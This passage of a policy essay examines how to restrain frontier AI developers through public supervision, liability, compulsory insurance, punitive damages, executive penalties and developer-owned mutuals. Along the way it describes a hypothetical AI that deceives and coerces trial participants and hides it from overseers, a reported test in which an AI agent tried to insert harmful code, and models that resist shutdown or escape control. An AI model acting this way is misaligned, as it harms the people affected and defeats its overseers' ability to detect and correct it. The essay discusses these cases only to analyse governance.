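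A public supervisor should decide whether to halt a model, and answer for that decision, using evidence from evaluators. The authority should not pass to METR or any other private evaluator. METR's staff may judge the risk better than Anthropic's executives do, but outsiders did not choose them either. Part of the decision could be automatic, like the limits on bank payouts. The supervisor could announce in advance that no developer may start a larger training run while it has a serious finding that is overdue for correction, so officials would not have to confront a powerful company each time.

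An automatic rule would sometimes stop a developer because of an evaluator's mistake, so the developer should be able to appeal quickly. The rule would also give evaluators a reason to hesitate before calling a finding serious. Bank examiners face the same pressure, and it seems to have slowed them at Silicon Valley Bank.

### What makes AI harder to examine

Few people can assess a frontier model, and developers employ many of them. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people could study one question at one company for eleven weeks. Continuous supervision of five or six developers, with separate staff for biological weapons, computer security and alignment, would probably need several hundred people. The shortage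 is a reason to start training evaluators soon, and to let a public supervisor hire organisations like METR while it builds its own staff.

Evaluators also have no settled measure of the risk. A bank examiner can say that a bond desk is 10 million over its limit, but METR's estimate of the pace of research at Anthropic ran from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, which leaves open whether it had passed the threshold of two. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but nobody thinks the company's models are improving 12 times faster. The chance of a catastrophe is even harder to measure than the pace of research.

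Bank examiners can reduce some uncertainty by comparing banks. They could see that Silicon Valley Bank had three times as many findings as its peers. With only a handful of frontier developers, an evaluator cannot easily tell what is normal, and the developers may all share the same weakness. Comparison can still help a little. When METR included other developers' models in its analysis, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. Either Anthropic's earlier progress had looked slower than it was, or its models are less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models. A supervisor with the same access to every developer could search their internal records for the answer.

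Inspection is still useful despite these difficulties. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evidence inside Anthropic changed the minds of experts. Legislators could require that kind of access now, before anyone agrees on how to measure the risk. But unless they also give a public body the power to act, evaluators may find the next danger in time and still have to leave the response to the company.

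## Liability, insurance and personal penalties as checks

An evaluator who finds a danger needs someone with the power to act on it. Economists have long proposed relying less on officials by making whoever takes a risk pay for the harm it does to others. If a developer expected to bear society's whole loss from a disaster, its break-even point would match society's, and nobody would have to tell it how much risk to accept. But the worst losses are larger than any developer, insurer or manager can pay.

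### Firms that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party judgment proof if it cannot pay in full what a court orders. A small developer worth $1 billion is judgment proof for a disaster costing $20 billion, and has no financial reason to care about the other $19 billion.

Suppose this developer would earn 100 million from a release with a 5 per cent chance of causing the disaster, and a safeguard costing 60 million would cut that chance to 0.1 per cent. The table uses these invented figures to compare the developer's choices with and without a law that makes it insure the missing 19 billion, assuming the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

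| Choice (millions of dollars) | Safeguard | Premium | Expected loss of its own money | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, no safeguard | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| No insurance, safeguard | 60 | 0 | 1 | 39 |
| Insurance, no safeguard | 0 | 950 | 50 | −900 |
| Insurance, safeguard | 60 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

An uninsured developer earns more by skipping the safeguard. Insurance changes this by charging the developer a premium this year for the risk of a distant disaster, so the developer buys the safeguard. Insurance has to be compulsory because the developer earns more without it.

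The insurer must also be able to observe the safeguard. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that compulsory cover tends to make firms more careful when insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful when they cannot. If the insurer charged the same premium with or without the safeguard and also covered the developer's own billion, the safeguard would save the developer nothing. Shavell adds that compulsory cover may keep some poorer firms out of an activity even when excluding them is undesirable.

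Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites evidence from polluting industries that firms respond to the incentives created by liability and insurance rules. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that firms' efforts to escape liability had added about 20 per cent to the number of small US corporations between 1967 and 1980. A developer could similarly release a risky model through a subsidiary with little money. Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of Texas oil and gas found that when the state required producers to carry a form of insurance, about 6 per cent left the industry, and the environmental record of the small firms that stayed improved greatly.

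Compulsory insurance is a much weaker check on a large developer. The developer in the earlier example was worth 500 billion and could cause a 5 trillion disaster. Its break-even risk was 2 per cent, against society's 0.2 per cent. Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover at most about 20 billion for one company. Adding that to what the developer stands to lose lowers its break-even risk to 1.92 per cent (10/520). Closing the gap would take 4.5 trillion of cover, about four times the spare capital of all US property and casualty insurers, which Trout puts at 1.1 trillion.

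Trout accepts that insurers would do little about this problem at the biggest companies, and expects them to help mainly by correcting founders' overconfidence and paying for safety research that no single developer wants to fund. These benefits are real, but they would not bring the developer's own risk appetite much closer to society's.

### What insurers will cover

Weil, a law professor, said in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that insurance policies tend to top out at around 10 billion dollars. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that private insurers will cope with AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions, but describes larger ones as "all but uninsurable". Its examples are the collapse of critical infrastructure and attacks with biological or nuclear weapons, which are among the disasters that safety frameworks are chiefly meant to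 prevent.

The available cover is much smaller than that. Trout reports that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover to cost 6 to 10 per cent of the policy's limit, and expects insurers not to offer much more than $500 million. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers as pulling back.

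At a premium rate of 10 per cent, a 300 million policy would cost 30 million a year. If the premium covered only expected claims, the insurer would be predicting a full payout every ten years on average. It has no evidence for that, and the price mostly reflects how little it knows. A high premium can still discourage a release, but a regulator should not read it as an estimate of the risk.

Deliberate attacks are particularly hard to insure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists among its criteria that losses should happen by chance and that insurers can assess their probability and severity. But a terrorist chooses when to strike and can learn from failed attempts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse.

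Insurers have a mixed record with new dangers. In 2017 two large cyberattacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about 3 billion dollars of insured losses, yet US cyber insurers' losses that year came to only 32.4 per cent of their premiums. Trout takes this as a sign that they had priced the risk well overall, while noting that they had excluded or capped many catastrophic losses. Life insurers, who model epidemics, came through COVID-19 fairly well, but property insurers lost heavily because they hadn't realised their policies exposed them to a pandemic. Insurers seem able to price a danger tolerably well if they have thought of it, even with poor data, but they may not have thought of the next AI disaster.

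### Damages for a near miss

If nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, a court could make the developer pay for the risk earlier. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes doing this when an AI system causes modest harm that could easily have been far worse. The developer would pay compensation for the harm, plus *punitive damages* for the catastrophe it risked.

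Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in all. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion (0.002 × $1 trillion), so each participant would receive another $20 million.

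The award would often have to be larger still. Suppose only one in ten such deployments leads to a lawsuit. A developer that had to pay 2 billion per lawsuit would then expect to pay an average of only 200 million per deployment, a tenth of the risk it created. Weil told AXRP that courts should spread the cost of unrealised risks across the cases that do reach them, which here would mean 20 billion per lawsuit. Trout thinks that is about the most any insurer would cover.

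Existing US law would make the punitive damages in Weil's example hard to award. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they treat awards that are a high multiple of the compensation as constitutionally suspect. In Weil's example, the ratio of punitive damages to compensation is 200 to 1. State courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but they could not repeal a constitutional limit.

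Proving the link between the small harm and the large risk is harder. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 per cent, the damages would be 200 million, and at 2 per cent they would be 20 billion. Each side would bring an expert, and honest experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of 100. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* suggests evidence such as a system's tendency to deceive, seek power or resist shutdown. This could show that a system was dangerous, but a jury could not tell from it whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.02 per cent or 2 per cent.

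Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of this kind, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. Juries need only be right on average, since a developer responds to what it expects to pay. The reply is fair, but errors average out only over many cases. There might be very few, so developers might never find out if juries' estimates were consistently ten times too low.

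Developers could also work hard to prevent small, embarrassing incidents while doing little about the catastrophic risk. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The remedy would be for courts to award the most damages when the precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. In the clinical trial, a rule that stops the system from contacting volunteers would prevent the lawsuit but leave a deceptive system in place. Better ways to detect deception would reduce both the small harm and the large risk.

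The proposal also depends on someone having been harmed. In the British test of July 2026, an AI agent tried to slip harmful code into a software project, and a reviewer rejected it. That was a near miss in the ordinary sense, but because no harm resulted, there would have been little to sue over. Weil accepts that the scheme fails if catastrophes tend to come without smaller incidents first. It is worth trying for misbehaviour that appears early, because it would reward developers for finding new ways to reduce risk, which a fixed rule seldom does.

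### Shareholders who had to pay twice

Limited liability also caps the damages a company can pay at what the company is worth. Congress once partly suspended this protection for bank shareholders. From the 1860s, shareholders in a failed national bank could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. Many states had similar rules for state-chartered banks. This *double liability* lasted until the 1930s, when federal deposit insurance replaced it as the way to protect depositors.

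In the earlier formula, owners who could lose twice the developer's worth would break even at a risk of 1 per cent instead of 2. But Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller found in 1992 that receivers of failed national banks had recovered only about half of what they demanded from shareholders. If the same share were recovered from a developer's owners, they would break even at a risk of about 1.3 per cent (10/750), still more than six times society's break-even risk.

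Benjamin Esty found in 1998 that banks with stricter shareholder liability held fewer risky assets and were less likely to buy more of them when the bank's net worth fell. The second finding matters because a nearly bankrupt firm has the most reason to gamble. Richard Grossman found in 2001 that double liability was associated with less risk in calm periods, but not during widespread financial distress. Kris Mitchener and Gary Richardson found in 2013 that banks in states with double liability borrowed less relative to their capital, so they could survive larger losses on their loans.

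These studies are better evidence than a single comparison would be, though states that chose the rule may have differed from the others in other ways. The studies also measured risk to the bank rather than harm to outsiders.

Reviving the rule for AI would require some changes. US companies now often give their shares a face value of a fraction of a cent, so the law would have to base liability on the price investors paid. Pension funds and foreign investors might sell to people who are harder to collect from. But investors who could have to pay after a disaster would at least have a reason to ask a developer's directors about the risk beforehand.

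### The nuclear scheme

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required the nuclear industry to carry insurance and limited its liability. Private insurers would not cover the largest conceivable accident, and companies would not build reactors without cover. At first the government agreed to pay up to 500 million dollars above the private insurance. Amendments in 1975 began to replace this commitment with payments from reactor operators. The table shows the scheme after its most recent adjustments.

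| Layer | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | A pool of private insurers | 500 million dollars |
| Charges after an accident | The operators of all US power reactors, whoever caused it | About 158 million per reactor, plus 5 per cent for legal costs |
| Anything above that | Nobody is obliged to pay, and Congress must decide what to do | No fixed amount |

With about 95 reactors, the first two layers total roughly $16 billion. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No accident has yet used the second layer. A severe one could easily exhaust it, since Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion.

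Nuclear operators must help pay for accidents at each other's plants, which gives each a reason to watch the others. Reddy, who writes a newsletter, attributes the rise of the industry's self-policing body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, partly to operators' fear of paying for someone else's negligence. The charge is the same for well-run and badly run reactors, so the pressure to improve comes from other operators and from insurers' inspections. The effect of insurance is also hard to isolate, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every plant and can shut it down.

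Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, suggests a similar charge on frontier developers after a catastrophe caused by any of them. If each of five developers had to pay up to 20 billion, victims could draw on up to 100 billion, or 2 per cent of the 5 trillion disaster. The charge would hardly change the careless developer's incentives, because it would lose everything either way. But its four rivals could each lose up to 20 billion, which would give them a reason to complain about that developer.

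The cap on liability is more controversial. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, treats nuclear power as a successful precedent and favours limiting AI developers' liability while making them pay even when they were not negligent. Weil objects that a cap leaves the public to bear the largest losses. Weil leaves open whether a cap made sense for reactors, but points out that regulators at least know how to make reactors safe, whereas nobody can write rules that would guarantee the safety of a highly capable AI system. Weil's argument is stronger as long as AI has no regulator as powerful as the nuclear one, because a cap would then reduce what developers pay for the very disasters to which they already give too little weight.

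### Penalties for the people in charge

Managers often keep what they earned before their firm collapsed. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and the top five at Lehman Brothers together took out about 2.4 billion dollars in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008.

Regulators responded by making banks hold back part of each bonus for several years. The bank can cancel the unpaid part if something goes wrong, and a *clawback* lets it demand back money it has already paid. British rules allow clawback for at least seven years after an award. In 2025 regulators cut the time banks must hold back senior managers' bonuses from up to eight years to four, after complaints that the rules made it hard to recruit.

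If a bank holds back 1.2 million pounds of an executive's 2 million pound bonus, that is enough to matter to most people, but it would matter little to an AI founder with several billion dollars of shares. Holding back shares rather than cash ties managers more closely to shareholders, who may want more risk than society does. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found in 2011 that banks whose chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders did no better in the financial crisis, and possibly did worse.

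Pay that managers lose if their firm fails looks more promising. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal found that banks whose chief executives held more of their wealth in pensions and deferred pay, relative to shares, in 2006 were less likely to come close to default in the financial crisis. But cautious executives may have preferred to be paid this way, so the pay itself may not have reduced the risk.

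A study of New England banks by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran comes closer to showing cause and effect. Bankers there could be personally liable when their bank failed. In the 19th century, new laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Banks run by men who married under the new laws borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest where the wife was rich. The date of a banker's wedding probably had little to do with his judgement, so this is good evidence that managers take more risk when less of their own money is exposed.

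Britain also holds senior bankers responsible for particular areas of a bank's work. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A separate law allows up to seven years in prison for a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail.

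Most firms told the Bank of England in a 2020 review that the regime had improved behaviour, but they had an incentive to tell their regulator that its rules work. Penalties have been rare and fairly small. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which broke down and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for not properly checking that a supplier was ready.

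Personal responsibility has an advantage over damages and insurance because a regulator can punish a manager for breaking a rule before anyone has died. A law could require each developer to name the person responsible for, say, protecting its models from theft. Anthropic already has an employee in charge of its safety policy. But the British test is whether a manager took reasonable steps to follow the rules. If no rule limits the level of risk, an executive who carefully documents a 1 in 100 chance of disaster and approves the release may have done nothing punishable.

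### A mutual insurer owned by developers

A *mutual* is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Benjamin Franklin helped found a fire insurance mutual in Philadelphia in 1752, and it encouraged people to build in brick. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual for frontier AI. The companies' own money would be at stake, and the mutual would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool safety research. All three writers come from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance.

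Trout's 2025 article explains how a government could get AI developers to form a mutual. The government would require a few leading developers to carry at least about 2 billion dollars of cover for named catastrophes, including biological and nuclear attacks. Developers could not meet the requirement through a *captive*, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent. Few ordinary insurers would sell such policies, so the developers would have to form a mutual to provide them. If they failed to, the government could force existing insurers into a joint pool that had to offer cover at a higher price.

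A mutual could draw on expertise that ordinary insurers lack, since members could lend it engineers, as nuclear operators have done. It would also have a good reason to fund research, because the savings would stay with its members instead of going to a competing insurer's customers. But Trout warns that if developers were liable only when they fell below the industry's usual standard of care, a single insurer might prefer to keep that standard low.

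A mutual insurer's weak point is that the developers it covers also own it. Suppose five members each put up 4 billion dollars, and one of them wants to release a model that could bring a 20 billion dollar claim. The other four could lose 16 billion between them, so they have good reason to examine the model. But if all five want to release similar models, none has a reason to insist on stricter terms. A disaster that frightened customers away from AI would also hurt all the members financially just as the claim arrived. A mutual would therefore be useful for restraining the most careless developer but would do little to restrain the industry as a whole.

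### Putting a cost on imaginary disasters

The mutual would have almost no past claims to learn from. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying a method the US Treasury uses for terrorism insurance. Each year the Treasury describes an attack that has never happened, and insurers must estimate what it would cost them and the government.

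In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and how quickly the cloud service recovers. Insurers calculate the losses from property damage, lost business and disability claims, and how much of the total the government would pay. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, total losses came to more than 240 billion dollars. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90 per cent respond. The programme costs 4 to 7 million dollars a year.

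An AI version of the yearly exercise could describe a model that escapes its developer's control or helps someone make a pathogen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts of AI risk have trouble listing the possible catastrophes and tend to infer future dangers only from past ones. A yearly exercise would address both problems. A similar exercise might have warned property insurers about pandemics.

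In the exercise, insurers assume a disaster has happened and estimate what it would cost. They do not estimate how likely it is, so the exercise cannot by itself produce a premium or show that a developer's risk is acceptable. Carpenter and colleagues hope that underwriting would give less weight to the least plausible disasters, but insurers have little opportunity to do that when they must assume the disaster has happened. Carpenter and colleagues also concede that AI catastrophes, unlike a bomb in one city, could be global and set off one another.

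A separate part of the law requires certain insurers to offer terrorism insurance to businesses. The government shares the largest losses, up to a yearly limit of 100 billion dollars for the whole programme. The table shows who would decide what under the nuclear scheme and the proposals for AI.

| Scheme | Who sets the price | On what data | Could the insurer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear site insurance | The insurers' pool | Inspections and operating records | In principle, and a plant needs proof of cover to run |
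| Nuclear charges after an accident | Congress | None about the particular plant | No |
| Developers' mutual | Its managers, who answer to the developers | Model tests and incident reports, with almost no claims | Yes, unless the law forbids it |
| Forced pool of insurers | The insurers, under state regulators | Much the same | No |
| AI disaster exercise | Nobody | An official scenario and insurers' own loss models | It offers no cover, but insurers have to answer |

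If cover is compulsory, a developer that the mutual insurer turns down cannot release its model. The mutual therefore has something close to a regulator's power to block, which it would use on behalf of a handful of AI companies. If it cannot refuse cover, the decision goes back to the developer, which can release its model as long as it pays the premium.

### Harm that nobody could pay for

Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a chain of hospitals, investigators trace the attack to that model, and the losses come to 5 billion dollars. Liability and insurance suit a case like this because the developer can pay, an insurer can cover part of the cost, and the courts still function. If the insurer had offered a lower premium for better monitoring, the developer might have prevented the attack.

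If someone uses a model to design a pathogen and is never caught, nobody will know which model helped, and the victims will have no one to sue. Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, which is more than any private insurer could cover. Weil recommends making insurers disclose their assessments of such risks and keeping the risks under public oversight, because premiums will not reflect them. Weil also argues that the same precautions often reduce both small and large risks. However, a developer would stop paying for precautions once they had dealt with the losses it could be charged for.

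Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure these disasters through a compulsory programme that would charge developers according to the risk they create. For a 1 per cent chance of a 5 trillion dollar disaster, the fair premium is 50 billion dollars, five times what the release would earn in the earlier example. At 0.1 per cent it is 5 billion, and the release goes ahead. Officials would therefore still need to estimate the probability, as well as put a monetary value on the lives lost. Trout notes that for existential risks governments are judgment proof too.

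Even a perfectly calculated insurance premium would let a developer impose any risk it could afford, although the people exposed had not agreed to the price and would not receive the money if they died. A public body could use premiums, damages and personal penalties to make developers more careful below a limit on irreversible harm, but it would have to set that limit on other grounds.
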